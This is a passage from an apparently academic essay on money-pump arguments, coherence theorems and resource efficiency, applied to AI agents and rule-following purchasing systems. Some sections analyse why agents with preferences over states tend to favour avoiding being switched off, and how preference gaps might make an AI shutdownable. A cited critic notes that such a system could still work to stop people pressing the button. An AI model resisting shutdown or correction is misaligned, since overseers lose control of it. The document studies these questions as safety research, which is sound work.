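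Verbeek argues in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* that the mother either lets something irrelevant to her own values decide, or fails to look forward. He also considers avoiding this by redescribing the outcomes. If "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because I said so" are different outcomes, the mother can satisfy expected utility and look only forward, since a second toss adds nothing to fairness. But she does so by including part of the history in the outcome, as Maurice did.

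*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) raises the related question of whether an agent's attitude to gambles can itself be one of its ends. If it can, an agent with preferences like the mother's may be getting what it wants, and nobody can show from its choices over time that it is irrational.

Hammond acknowledges that his theorem needs a fixed domain of consequences that ought to matter to the agent, and everything the theorem yields depends on that domain. An agent that cares whether it kept a promise, or whether its user gave permission earlier, cares about something that has already happened. The theorem applies to this agent only if the promise or the permission counts as part of the consequence.

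### What consistent preferences predict

A mathematical result from 2021 shows how much it matters whether outcomes are states or histories. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it reach any one of three others. In 18 of the 24 possible rankings of these four states, the favourite is one that the agent can reach only by staying on. More generally, for any consistent ranking of states, most of the rankings produced by swapping the labels on the outcomes favour staying on and keeping options open in environments of this kind. When outcomes are states, an agent's consistency is therefore some evidence about how it will behave.

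Now suppose the agent ranks complete records of what it did and observed. It acts three times, choosing between two actions each time, and the world responds predictably. There are eight possible records, four following each first action. This is true even if one first action switches the agent off, because a model of this kind still records what the agent attempts afterwards. Across all possible rankings, the top-ranked record follows each first action equally often. So knowing that the agent's preferences over these records are consistent doesn't help us predict what it will do.

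The first half of the result is a count of possible rankings. Training doesn't pick a ranking at random, so the proportions don't give the probability that a real AI system will resist being switched off. Still, they are a reason to doubt that consistency is completely neutral between ways of behaving, if an agent's preferences are about states, which a money pump doesn't show.

The argument therefore needs an extra assumption. Shah later gave an example of one that would be enough, that there is some resource the agent does not value for its own sake. Waste is then easy to define. Suppose a driver wants to be in Palo Alto and does not value petrol for its own sake. He has wasted petrol if he could have got there with more left in the tank and has some other use for it. He can't reply that he liked using it up, because the assumption rules that out.

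The assumption is often easy to make for a particular system. A bacterium swimming in search of food has limited energy, and a biologist can reasonably ask whether it uses that energy well. What counts as a resource depends on the surroundings, since money would be useless to someone alone in another star system. The assumption is harder to justify in the abstract argument, which starts from intelligence alone and considers no particular system.

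This assumption, like the one needed to exclude people who give their money away, is already a claim about final aims. It is a weak claim because it doesn't say what else the agent wants, so it fits the thesis that money-pump arguments only stop an agent wasting resources.

### Replies on behalf of the money pump

Shah's recipe assigns preferences to an agent based on how it has acted. One reply is that an agent's real preferences are inside it and others can't assign them. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy where they are. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple has a reason to change something.

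The same could be true of an AI assistant that keeps giving away its user's money in dealings over a gym membership and gets nothing in return. Perhaps it wanted exactly that series of payments, but more likely it wants its user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs the two differently from one choice to the next. If it can notice this and change its policy, it has a reason to do so by its own standards, and an outsider can't remove that reason by redescribing what it did. Some go on to argue that this pressure makes agents more goal-directed, which is a further claim. Dreier similarly asks Maurice what he in fact cares about, so the defence has support from someone who wanted no outside rules about what to care about.

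This seems to me the best answer to the recipe, but it works only for systems that already have something like preferences. It wouldn't apply to the twitching robot if the robot had none.

Another reply is that the preferences which excuse circular trades are contrived. If the fruit agent simply enjoyed swapping fruit, it would also pay to swap an apple for a pear, which it refuses to do. Its trades would fit a liking for swapping in one direction only, but nobody would have suggested that liking before seeing the trades.

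Preferences of this kind can also take a lot of memory to encode. One of Shah's examples is an agent whose action after every possible history came from a random draw. If it can observe ten different things at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of observations after 20 steps, and a utility function that favours exactly its choices would need an entry for each, which is more than any system could store. Some people also expect training to remove such preferences.

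Preferences about histories vary in complexity. "Always twitch" and "keep promises" each take two words to state. A rule against complicated preferences would therefore exclude the random agent but not the promise-keeper. Such a rule can restore some content to the argument, but it doesn't show that agents must care only about states.

A related proposal is to count histories as the same outcome whenever nobody would care about the difference and no process that selects or trains agents would respond to it. Nobody minds whether a robot twitches left-right-left or right-left-right, so the two would count as one outcome, and no utility function could favour the first over the second. Money-pump arguments would then have implications for real systems, but those implications would depend on what the people doing the selecting care about and what the selection processes respond to. According to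 the thesis, we should expect an agent's aims to come from the same source.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has a more basic doubt. He doesn't think anyone has explained what it means for a real agent to be coherent, in the sense of maximising expected utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns hypothetical choices, made at a single moment, between gambles with known odds, whereas real agents choose over time with incomplete information. An observer who doesn't know an agent's beliefs can make almost any choice look coherent by assuming that the agent has strange beliefs or was indifferent between the options. A real agent also never returns to exactly the same state, because it is at least a little older and remembers what happened in between.

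Ngo compares expected utility with health points, the number in a video game that falls as a character takes damage. The character dies when it reaches zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, for example that having more is always better. Real people also die if they take too much damage, so the number has something to do with health. But a doctor trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn little about cells or metabolism. Ngo worries that people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities make the same mistake.

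One reply to Ngo is that proving doctors should use something like health points when deciding whom to treat first would be a real advance, even if the proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo accepts that such a system could help with that decision but denies that it would help anyone design a liver. The thesis about thrift needs only the first, more modest use. A company can check whether its purchasing agent paid more than necessary for the same goods without a general theory of coherent agents, though it must decide what counts as the same goods.

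## What using resources efficiently requires

An hour on a given type of graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that most AI systems run on) is much the same whoever sells it, so it is easy to check whether an agent trades GPU-hours sensibly. Suppose an AI system that manages computing for a research laboratory will pay $3 for a GPU-hour when it plans experiments, but will sell one for $2 when it balances the accounts. Anyone who notices can buy an hour from it for $2 and sell it back for $3. Each time, the laboratory ends up with the same hour and one dollar less, so a hundred round trips cost it $100.

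The system's exchange rate, meaning how much of one resource it will give up for a unit of another, depends on which task it is doing. To stop the loss, its highest buying price must never exceed its lowest selling price. It could buy and sell GPU-hours at $2.50, or $1, or $40. It could also buy at up to $2 and sell at no less than $3. So avoiding the loss doesn't require the system to have a single rate, let alone one that reflects what a GPU-hour is worth to the laboratory.

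Losses are harder to spot when they involve three resources. Suppose the system pays $3 for a GPU-hour, trades ten GPU-hours for an hour of an engineer's time, and sells an hour of an engineer's time for $25. It never buys and sells the same thing at two prices, but it loses $5 each time it completes the cycle, because it spends $30 on GPU-hours and gets $25 for the engineer's hour. If the other two rates stay the same, the system should not sell the engineer's hour for less than $30.

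Yudkowsky gives an example without money in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she began with, because she gave up four apples for each orange and got back only two and three. She is worse off if she likes apples at all, whatever an orange is worth to her. Yudkowsky says that, for any number of fruits, either there are relative values that would explain all of Alice's trades, or other trades would have left her with more fruit.

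### The price of a life

The hospital in Yudkowsky's essay comes from a psychology experiment published in 2000. People read about an administrator, Robert, who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or use the money for the hospital's other needs. Most of them were angry with Robert for even considering the question. But better equipment saves lives too. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a long list of options, including these:

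| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |

Suppose Robert cares only about how many lives he saves. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the other two options, he spends $1 million to save one person when $110,000 would have saved 103. If he instead saves as many people as his budget allows, someone who reads the list afterwards can find a price, perhaps $500,000 per life, such that he accepted the options that cost less per life and refused those that cost more.

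Robert needn't have a price per life in mind. If he accepted every option below $500,000 per life and refused every option above $600,000, with none in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. He may find the idea of pricing lives repugnant and just move money around until he can't save anyone else. He also doesn't value money for its own sake, only for the lives it could save elsewhere.

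The rule is exact only when each option is small compared with the budget. Robert can't spend $200 million to save 100,000 people, although that is only $2,000 per life. If he has $4 million left, he can't pay $5 million to save 15 people and may have to save eight instead.

Now suppose Robert cares more about children. He moves $100,000 from a programme that would save eight old people to one that saves two children. He saves six fewer lives, but this isn't wasteful if he thinks a ten-year-old's life matters as much as five seventy-year-olds'. His spending becomes wasteful if he also gives up saving one child elsewhere to save two old people. If he made that second trade twice, he would save the same number of children as he did originally and four fewer old people.

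### Dividing a budget

Robert's options come in lumps, but many resources can be divided finely. Suppose an agent has B units of a resource and several uses for it. If it gives x_i units to use i, it gets f_i(x_i) of some product, such as pages translated or bugs found. It gives each unit of that product a weight w_i. The agent's problem is then to

maximise Σ w_i f_i(x_i), subject to Σ x_i ≤ B.

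The standard method charges the agent a price λ for each unit it uses and finds the allocation that maximises

Σ w_i f_i(x_i) + λ(B − Σ x_i).

At the best allocation, a small change in any x_i makes no difference to this total, so

w_i f_i′(x_i) = λ

for every use that gets some of the resource. Here f_i′(x_i) is the extra product from a little more of the resource. If one use had a higher value of w_i f_i′(x_i) than another, the agent could do better by moving a little of the resource to it. A use gets nothing if even its first unit would be worth no more than λ. The number λ is the shadow price, or how much better the agent could do, by its own aims, with one more unit, so a positive shadow price means that the agent would gain from a bigger budget.

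For example, suppose the laboratory's system has 100 GPU-hours a day for translating documents and testing software. With x hours it translates 40√x pages, and with y hours it finds 10√y bugs. Both tasks have diminishing returns, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The first 25 hours of translation produce 200 pages, and the next 25 produce only about 83.

If the laboratory counts a bug as worth three pages, it wants to maximise 40√x + 30√y. The total is largest when 20/√x = 15/√y, and with x + y = 100 this gives 64 hours for translation and 36 for testing. The system then translates 320 pages and finds 60 bugs, which together are worth 500 pages. The shadow price of an hour is 20/8 = 15/6 = 2.5 pages, and with 101 hours the total would rise to about 502.5.

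An even split gives about 282.8 pages and 70.7 bugs on an average day, worth about 495 pages to a laboratory that counts a bug as three pages. It gives up some pages to find more bugs, which is worse for that laboratory but best for one that counts a bug as four pages. Any split that uses all 100 hours is efficient on a single day, since the system can't do more of one task without doing less of the other. So far, resource efficiency rules out only leaving hours idle.

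Efficiency rules out more if we look at two days together. Suppose the system uses the 64–36 split on Monday and reverses it on Tuesday, with new documents and software each day.

| | Hours translating | Hours testing | Pages | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 64 | 36 | 320 | 60 |
| Tuesday | 36 | 64 | 240 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 560 | 140 |
| Total with an even split on both days | 100 | 100 | 565.7 | 141.4 |

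With an even split on both days, the system would have translated more pages and found more bugs in the same number of hours. On Monday it acted as if a bug was worth three pages, and on Tuesday as if a bug was worth five and a third. The laboratory lost output because these rates were inconsistent, even though no trader was involved.

### Why the agent seems to maximise a weighted sum

The example used weights to work out the allocation, but with diminishing returns we can also work out the weights from an efficient allocation. On a graph, the combinations of pages and bugs that the system could produce form a region. Diminishing returns make this region bulge outwards with no dents, and the efficient combinations lie on its outer edge. At any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The line's slope gives an exchange rate between bugs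 and pages at which no other combination scores higher. So an efficient agent behaves as if it maximised some weighted sum, although at the ends of the edge one of the weights may be zero.

This can fail if the region has a dent. Suppose an agent must choose between three plans. The first writes ten pages and fixes no bugs, the second fixes ten bugs and writes no pages, and the third does four of each. None of them is wasteful, because none beats another on both counts. If fixing a bug is worth w pages, the plans score 10, 10w and 4 + 4w. The third plan matches or beats the first only if w is at least 3/2, and the second only if w is at most 2/3, so no value of w makes it the best choice. An agent that chooses it therefore isn't maximising any weighted sum, though it may be maximising something else, such as the smaller of the two numbers. If it cared only about averages, it could do better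 by tossing a coin between the first two plans, which would give it five of each on average.

The same mathematics applies to uncertainty, with possible events in place of tasks. Suppose a farmer wants the largest harvest and must divide his land between two crops before he knows whether the summer will be wet or dry. His plan is efficient if no other plan does at least as well in both kinds of summer and better in one. If he can divide the land as finely as he likes, there is some p between 0 and 1 for which his plan maximises

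p × (harvest if wet) + (1 − p) × (harvest if dry).

The weights look like probabilities, and he looks like someone maximising his expected harvest. If he hears a forecast first, his choice after a forecast of rain matters only in summers when he would have heard that forecast, so he can ignore the others. This amounts to updating his probabilities on the forecast. But p need not match how often summers are actually wet, and the derivation assumes from the start that he wants a large harvest.

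We can learn more about someone's goals from many decisions than from one. If someone eats at the worst-rated restaurant on a website, perhaps he likes bad food. If he also eats at the best-rated restaurants on another website, it gets harder to find any feature of the restaurants that he could be trying to maximise, and with enough choices like these there may be none.

### What the weights leave open

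In each of these cases the agent already pursues something. Robert wants to save lives, the laboratory wants pages and bugs, and the farmer wants a harvest. Efficiency requires a consistent exchange rate between such things, but it gives no reason to add new ones. If the laboratory has no interest in poetry, it can give poetry zero weight and no GPU-hours without wasting anything.

Yudkowsky agrees, and says that his theorem doesn't show which things to value or how much to value them relative to one another. But the question of relative value causes some difficulty for the premise that an agent need only manage its resources consistently. When Robert wastes money by giving up old people for children in one department and children for old people in another, he can't fix this just by being more careful with money. He has to decide how many old people he would give up to save a child, which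 is a question about his final aims. Two, three or four would each stop the waste. So the pressure to avoid waste can make an agent settle how its final aims compare, although it doesn't favour one answer over another.

The result in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* has the same limit, though it involves neither trades nor an exploiter. It assumes that the agent's actions have predictable effects and that only the final state of the world has value. Imagine a robot that can move from any room of a house to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. It passes up the hall when it starts in the kitchen, and the kitchen when it starts in the hall. If it is doing as well as it can, the two rooms must be equally good places to end up. The same is true of every pair of rooms, so its behaviour fits only values that make all the rooms equal.

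The theorem generalises this. A way of behaving fits only equal values for all the possible final states exactly when its contradictory choices link those states together. This also holds approximately, since an agent that does nearly as well as possible can make contradictory choices only between states of nearly equal value. The theorem applies only if value depends solely on the final state. If the robot could also get value from each step along the way, any behaviour would be the best for some set of values, as in Shah's recipe. The theorem can therefore show that the robot isn't trying to reach any particular room, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to try to reach one.

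### Resources as links between decisions

The AI researcher John Wentworth has suggested a way of thinking about resources that makes thrift and goals look much harder to separate. He thinks a good theorem about coherence would derive what counts as a resource instead of assuming it. On his account, an agent makes decisions in many mostly unrelated settings, and resources are the few quantities through which a decision in one setting affects the others. In a strategy game, a player may build and lose hundreds of units, but what matters much later is mostly how much gold and timber is left.

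The laboratory's GPU-hours fit this description. If the laboratory subtracts 2.5 pages from the translation group's total for every hour the group uses, the group will have the most pages left by using 64 hours. The testers, who lose the same number of pages per hour and get credit for three pages per bug, will use 36. Neither group needs to know anything about the other beyond this shadow price.

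On Wentworth's view, the ultimate resource is the range of actions an agent can take, and an agent that wastes nothing in one setting keeps as much freedom as possible in the others. Its trade-offs show how much control over one setting it would give up for control over another, which he says we can interpret as "something-like-utility". If so, someone who knew all these exchange rates would know a good deal about what the agent wants. Any agent trying to influence distant events would also have to compete for the same few quantities.

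This is a serious challenge to the idea that thrift is a separate skill an agent can apply to any aims. But we infer the agent's aims from its choices. If we know that the laboratory divides its hours 64 to 36, we can work out that it treats a bug as worth three pages, but not why. A laboratory that treated a bug as worth four pages would be just as thrifty. Exchange rates also don't always reveal final aims. A laboratory that translates documents because it loves literature and one that does it for the fees might divide their hours identically.

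Wentworth's proposal makes it seem less arbitrary to assume, as before, that there is some resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. If an agent acts in many settings and cares about anything beyond the present one, something will probably serve as that resource. But he describes the proposal as his best guess at a sketch and says that the existing theorems don't contain it. It may also leave out some links between settings. If the laboratory's system promises a client on Monday to keep a document secret, the promise restricts what the system can do in every other setting on Tuesday, but a promise isn't a quantity like gold or GPU-hours.

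### Options that an agent doesn't rank

The robot that never leaves its room wastes nothing, even though no ranking that puts some rooms above others fits its behaviour. Wentworth once used a similar example to argue that an agent can be safe from exploitation without a utility function. His agent won't swap an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one.

Such an agent may have a preferential gap between the two pizzas, meaning that it prefers neither and still would if one were slightly improved. Many people would have a gap between careers in accounting and music, and an extra dollar of salary for the accountant wouldn't make them prefer accounting. An agent with gaps violates completeness.

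In Gustafsson's example, a trader offers a woman an apple for her orange, and she refuses. He then exploits a gap in her preferences by selling her the same apple for the orange and a cent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a rule that prevents this: an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it likes less than that option. The woman turned down the apple, and she likes it more than an apple minus a cent, so she keeps her orange. This doesn't go against her preferences, since she never preferred the apple minus a cent to the orange.

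The rule never forces an agent to take something it likes less if the agent knows which offers are coming and plans ahead. Suppose an agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. It prefers A to B, so the rule forbids B and it must take C. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers B to C. But then it also prefers A to C, because its preferences are transitive, so both remaining options are worse than A. An agent that had planned ahead with knowledge of the offers would not have given up A for this choice.

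Thornley hopes to use gaps to build AI systems that people can safely shut down. If a system had a gap between having its shutdown button pressed and not, it would have no reason to use resources to bring about either. Philosophers have also defended gaps on other grounds. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences.

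Wentworth has since changed his mind. He and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with gaps in their preferences do miss out on something and will tend to fill those gaps. In their example, John and David share a pizza and sometimes get a chance to swap it for another. They swap only if both agree. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom.

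| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David have a preference gap between mushroom and anchovy and another between anchovy and pepperoni. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom, even though they both prefer pepperoni.

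They could agree beforehand that each will sometimes give up his veto. Suppose that over many evenings this changes ten pizzas from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni. John loses 10 units of utility on the first change and gains 20 on the second, while David gains 20 on the first and loses 10 on the second. The net effect is that ten mushroom pizzas become pepperoni and each of them is 10 units better off. If they never use their vetoes in these cases, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, with no gaps in its preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* extends the argument to a single agent with this kind of preference gap, arguing that the agent can gain by committing itself in advance.

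Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several weaknesses in their argument. John and David think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they swap pizzas. This might describe a short-sighted system whose designer or training process takes later consequences into account. John and David also have to agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find terms that suit them both.

Thornley replies that an agent that thinks ahead doesn't need the agreement. His broader rule, the Caprice Rule, also forbids an agent to settle for something when it could get something better by a different series of trades. If John and David can see that swapping mushroom for anchovy will let them swap anchovy for pepperoni, they make at least the first swap, so they won't end up with mushroom. They may then stop at anchovy, since as a pair they don't prefer pepperoni to it. If they can't foresee the second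 swap, they don't know that they have missed anything, so the loss gives them no reason to change.

He also points out that a designer may gain nothing by filling the gap in advance. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B, and chooses A with probability p. It is equally likely to be in a situation where choosing A means missing a slightly better A, or in one where choosing B means missing a slightly better B. Its chance of missing the better option is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. Filling the gap helps only if the designer knows which situation is more likely.

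Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which trades are coming, and that small decision trees are a poor model of a world with a huge number of opportunities. Thornley replies that an agent can treat uncertain future offers as gambles and apply his rule to them. This seems to answer the first objection, at least for an agent that can estimate the odds. The second is harder to assess without knowing what situations AI systems will face.

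*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley with formal results. Its rule for choosing builds on one of Bradley's. The agent identifies the acceptable plans among those still open to it, then picks any that wasn't previously worse than another of them. An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under broad conditions, this also holds when the agent is uncertain about what will happen.

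Each option the agent turns down restricts what it may choose later. According to the same post, if no new options appear, these accumulated restrictions never make the agent behave as if it had no gaps. If options appear that the agent hadn't thought possible, some gaps may close in practice, but not all of them. For example, if the agent can compare foods with foods, books with books and tools with tools, but can't compare across these groups, there are always at least three options between which its choice remains arbitrary.

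A critic of these results says that they only move the problem to the beginning, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts exactly like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. If so, a system that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might then work to keep people from pressing it.

The dispute is partly about how much behaviour we look at. A mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water in the opposite direction. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, and a preference for hay would explain everything it does. But if we watched it many times, we might see it sometimes go to the hay and sometimes to the water, even after someone added a handful of hay. A mule that liked both equally would always go to the hay once there was more of it. So the gap in the mule's preferences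 does affect its behaviour, but we can't detect it from a single walk. The critic is right that only the single walk matters if that is when someone needs to press the button.

The difference doesn't affect resource efficiency, because the mule wastes nothing either way. A gap also may not last. Thornley concedes that an agent's usual reason to protect its preferences, that it would otherwise make choices it now dislikes, doesn't seem to apply to gaps. If the mule came to prefer hay, it would do nothing it now objects to. Thornley thinks training could make gaps hard to preserve, although money-pump arguments don't.

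## Efficient agents whose final aims are not about outcomes

An agent can rank every option and still care most about how it behaves. The third premise is that such an agent can manage its resources consistently. The most direct way to test this premise is to build an agent like this.

Suppose the laboratory gives an AI system something to buy, a budget and some rules. The system ranks complete plans, each covering everything it would do from the first offer to the last. It compares two plans as follows:

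1. A plan that keeps all the rules ranks above one that breaks any of them.
2. If that doesn't separate them, a plan that finishes the task ranks above one that doesn't.
3. If they are still level, the plan that uses less of the budget ranks higher. Money beyond the original budget counts for nothing.

This ordering, which philosophers call lexical priority, works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match. The rules give the system an action-based aim, and the task gives it a bounded one.

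### A profit the system refuses

The system has $400 and must get 100 GPU-hours by Friday. One supplier charges $3 an hour. Another charges universities $2 an hour, on condition that they don't resell. A broker will pay $2.80 for any hour, whatever its source. The system has one rule, to keep the terms of every contract it signs. Here are four of its plans, from best to worst by its own ranking:

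| Plan | Keeps the rule? | Finishes the task? | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 100 hours at the university price | Yes | Yes | $200 |
| Buy 100 hours at the ordinary price | Yes | Yes | $300 |
| Buy nothing | Yes | No | $0 |
| Buy 200 hours at the university price and resell 100 | No | Yes | $120 |

The system buys 100 hours for $200 and turns the broker away, which costs the laboratory $80. That is a loss of money but not a loss by the system's ranking, which puts the only plan that saves the $80 last. The $200 purchase is also not what Gustafsson calls a souring of the $120 one, because the two plans differ in whether the system keeps its word as well as in cost. Reselling would still come last if the broker offered $50 an hour, which would cover the whole purchase.

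### Why no series of trades leaves it worse off

Suppose the system faces a finite number of offers, knows what they are, and knows what each of its plans would lead to.

1. Give each plan three numbers: 1 or 0 for keeping the rules, 1 or 0 for finishing the task, and minus the number of dollars used. Comparing these numbers from left to right puts any two plans in order or shows that they tie. If one plan ranks above a second and the second above a third, the first ranks above the third. The ranking is therefore complete and transitive.
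2. A finite number of offers allows only a finite number of plans, so at least one plan has nothing above it. The system chooses such a plan.
3. Partway through, the plans still open to the system are those that begin with what it has already done. Its chosen plan is one of them. The others were all available at the start, so none of them ranks above it. The system has no reason to switch, except perhaps to a plan that ties.
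4. The system therefore ends with a result at least as high in its ranking as any it could have had, including the result of refusing every offer.

This rules out missed gains as well as sure losses. It also avoids Gustafsson's objection that resolute agents stick to a plan when they would now prefer something else. The system never prefers something else, because its ranking is fixed and covers the whole plan, including past steps.

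The system does have to plan ahead. Suppose that on Monday someone offers it 100 hours for $200, usable only at weekends. If it took the cheapest offer each day, it would buy them and have $200 left on Wednesday, when the only hours usable before Friday's deadline cost $300. It would then miss the deadline, even though its original budget was enough to meet it.

The proof would work equally well if the first rule were to twitch constantly, so on its own it shows little more than Shah's construction did. But the third line of the ranking makes the system thrifty in a way that an observer can check, even though thrift is its lowest priority. Someone who saw the system pay $300 when it could have finished the same task for $200 without breaking a rule would know that it didn't have this ranking.

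### A trader and a chess player

Rules and competence can also be combined in other ways. For example, one trading program could always do whatever makes the most profit. A second program scores 1 for doing what the first would do in the same position, if that is legal. If it is illegal, the second program scores 1 for making no trade. Anything else scores 0.

The second program can get full marks at every step, so nobody can leave it with a result it ranks below another it could have had. It also makes a lot of money, since most of the profit-maximiser's trades are presumably legal. But suppose the profit-maximiser would use a stolen tip to make $10,000, and the best legal trade would make $6,000. The copying program would make nothing, while a program that put legality first and profit second would make $6,000.

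The copying program is only as thrifty as the program it copies, and it is less thrifty when it copies only part of a plan, which can happen because it copies one step at a time. For example, the profit-maximiser might legally buy shares on Monday because it intends to spread a false rumour about them on Tuesday. The copying program buys the shares too, does nothing on Tuesday, and may be left with shares it had no good reason to buy. Its owner has then lost money, although the program has lost nothing by its own scores. Someone who understood the program could exploit this by arranging to sell it those shares.

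A chess program ranks only legal moves, so it never compares winning on the board with hacking the tournament server or taunting its opponent. Existing chess programs work this way and play far better than any human. A rule that removes options from consideration, instead of being weighed against benefits, is a side constraint. Omohundro's robot also had the goal of winning at chess, but it could act anywhere in the world, so its options included stealing hardware.

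An exploiter can't money-pump a game-playing program that has no move for accepting a trade. The program passes up chances of winning that a less restricted player would take, but it ranks only moves and looks for the best one.

The laboratory's purchasing system is harder to confine in this way. Any list of its permitted actions would have to include sending emails, and the system could do almost anything by email, from ordering GPU-hours to committing fraud. So its rules have to cover what the emails say and what they bring about, and the system can be wrong about both.

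### Rules under uncertainty

Unlike a chess program, which can always check whether a move is legal, the purchasing system may not be able to determine whether lending hours to another university counts as reselling them.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how someone with an absolute rule should act when an action might break it. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, sets out the three answers they considered: avoid any action that might break the rule, avoid only actions that are certain to break it, or avoid actions whose chance of breaking it is above some limit.

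An agent that must avoid every chance of breaking a rule can do almost nothing. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives the example of an absolute duty to keep promises. Anything someone does today might break a promise they have forgotten making, so every action is wrong. Similarly, the purchasing system could sign no contract, because it might have misread it. If it instead picked the plan with the smallest chance of breaking a rule, it might spend its $400 on legal advice that cut the chance from one in a million to one in two million, and never buy a GPU-hour.

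The system gets something it wants for its money, so this isn't a sure loss. A strict rules-first ranking violates only continuity, the condition for which Gustafsson found no full money pump. But the system would be useless. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, finds similar problems in models that give absolute priority to avoiding some harm. These models permit circular choices, lead to paralysis, or let the smallest possible difference in value have extreme implications.

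The answer that only certainty counts fails the other way. Almost nothing is certain, so the rule would almost never apply.

One way out is to make the rule about something the agent can be sure of, such as its own intentions. Huemer considers this for the rule against harming innocent people. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender may know that he doesn't specifically intend to harm the innocent, because he doesn't care who lives there and his plan would work just as well if they were all soldiers. A rule that excuses him is too weak. If the rule condemns him because he had good reason to believe that the people were innocent, it must again specify how sure he has to be. A rule only against intending to breach a contract would be too weak in the same way, because it would let a system sign contracts it hadn't read.

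### Splitting a risk

The remaining option is for an absolute rule to forbid an act only when the chance that the act breaks the rule is above some limit. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, retells Smith and Jackson's example of the main problem with this. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot him. An absolute rule forbids killing anyone who is causing the danger innocently, but permits killing someone who is doing it on purpose. For each skier, the chance that he is innocent is just below the limit, so the rule permits shooting him. But the chance that at least one is innocent is above the limit, so the rule forbids shooting both.

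An exploiter can use this. Suppose the laboratory lets its system sell anonymous medical records, provided that it never reveals who a patient is. It may take a risk of up to 2 per cent. A buyer wants ten records, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving the patient away. If the buyer asks for all ten at once, the chance that at least one patient is identified is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent,

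and the system refuses. If the buyer asks for one record a day, the system agrees ten times and ends up with the risk it had refused.

The buyer has paid for every record, so the system has more money than before. But like the professor who broke three promises, it has lost part of a final aim, in this case some of its assurance that it will keep its rule. Premise 1 therefore fails here too. The buyer receives useful records, but this is separate from the system's loss.

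A limit on the chance of breaking a rule can also cost the system money. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that people who treat small enough probabilities as zero violate independence and continuity, and that money pumps can exploit them as a result. Suppose the system refuses a deal that would save the laboratory $50 because it has a 3 per cent chance of breaking a rule. Someone then offers, for a dollar, to toss a fair coin and go ahead with the deal only on heads. The chance of breaking the rule is now 1.5 per cent, which is within the limit, so the system pays. If the coin lands heads, the chance is 3 per cent again and the system pays another dollar to cancel. The system loses one dollar on tails and two on heads, and the deal never goes ahead.

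A system that looked ahead would see that it was going to cancel, so it would keep its dollar. Kosonen discusses several ways of avoiding exploitation but concludes that the pump still undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities.

It is also hard to say why the limit should be 2 per cent rather than 3. Tarsney tries to derive a limit, using the example of someone who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If keeping a promise is better than anything else and breaking one is worse than anything else, then once the chance that he promised reaches one half, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of value, so he should paint. Tarsney treats one half as a minimum, and admits that it looks far too lax for a judge who may be about to punish an innocent person.

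### Applying the limit to whole plans

One reply is that the system should add up its risks. If the 2 per cent limit covers the whole plan, the system can sell two records, for a total risk of 1.99 per cent, but must refuse to sell a third. In our version this stops the splitting, because the system judges ten daily sales as it would judge a single sale of ten records.

Lee-Stronach attributes a rule of this kind to the philosopher Patrick Hawley, under which an agent first discards every option above the limit and then chooses among the rest. Lee-Stronach objects that this may leave no options. Suppose a doctor must treat thirty patients, and drug A suits each of them with a probability of 90 per cent, while drug B suits the others. The chance that A suits all thirty is about 4 per cent, so giving it to everyone will almost certainly harm somebody, and every other combination is even more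 likely to do so. This problem matters less for a system that sells records, because it can always stop selling.

Huemer's objections apply more directly. Suppose a court convicts only if the chance that the defendant is innocent is below 0.002 per cent, a thousandth of a 2 per cent limit. Over a million trials at that risk, it would still convict about twenty innocent people. To stay within the limit, a society would have to give up trials or demand an absurd standard of proof. Likewise, an AI system that makes a million sales in its lifetime can keep the total risk to 2 per cent only if the average risk per sale is about one in fifty million.

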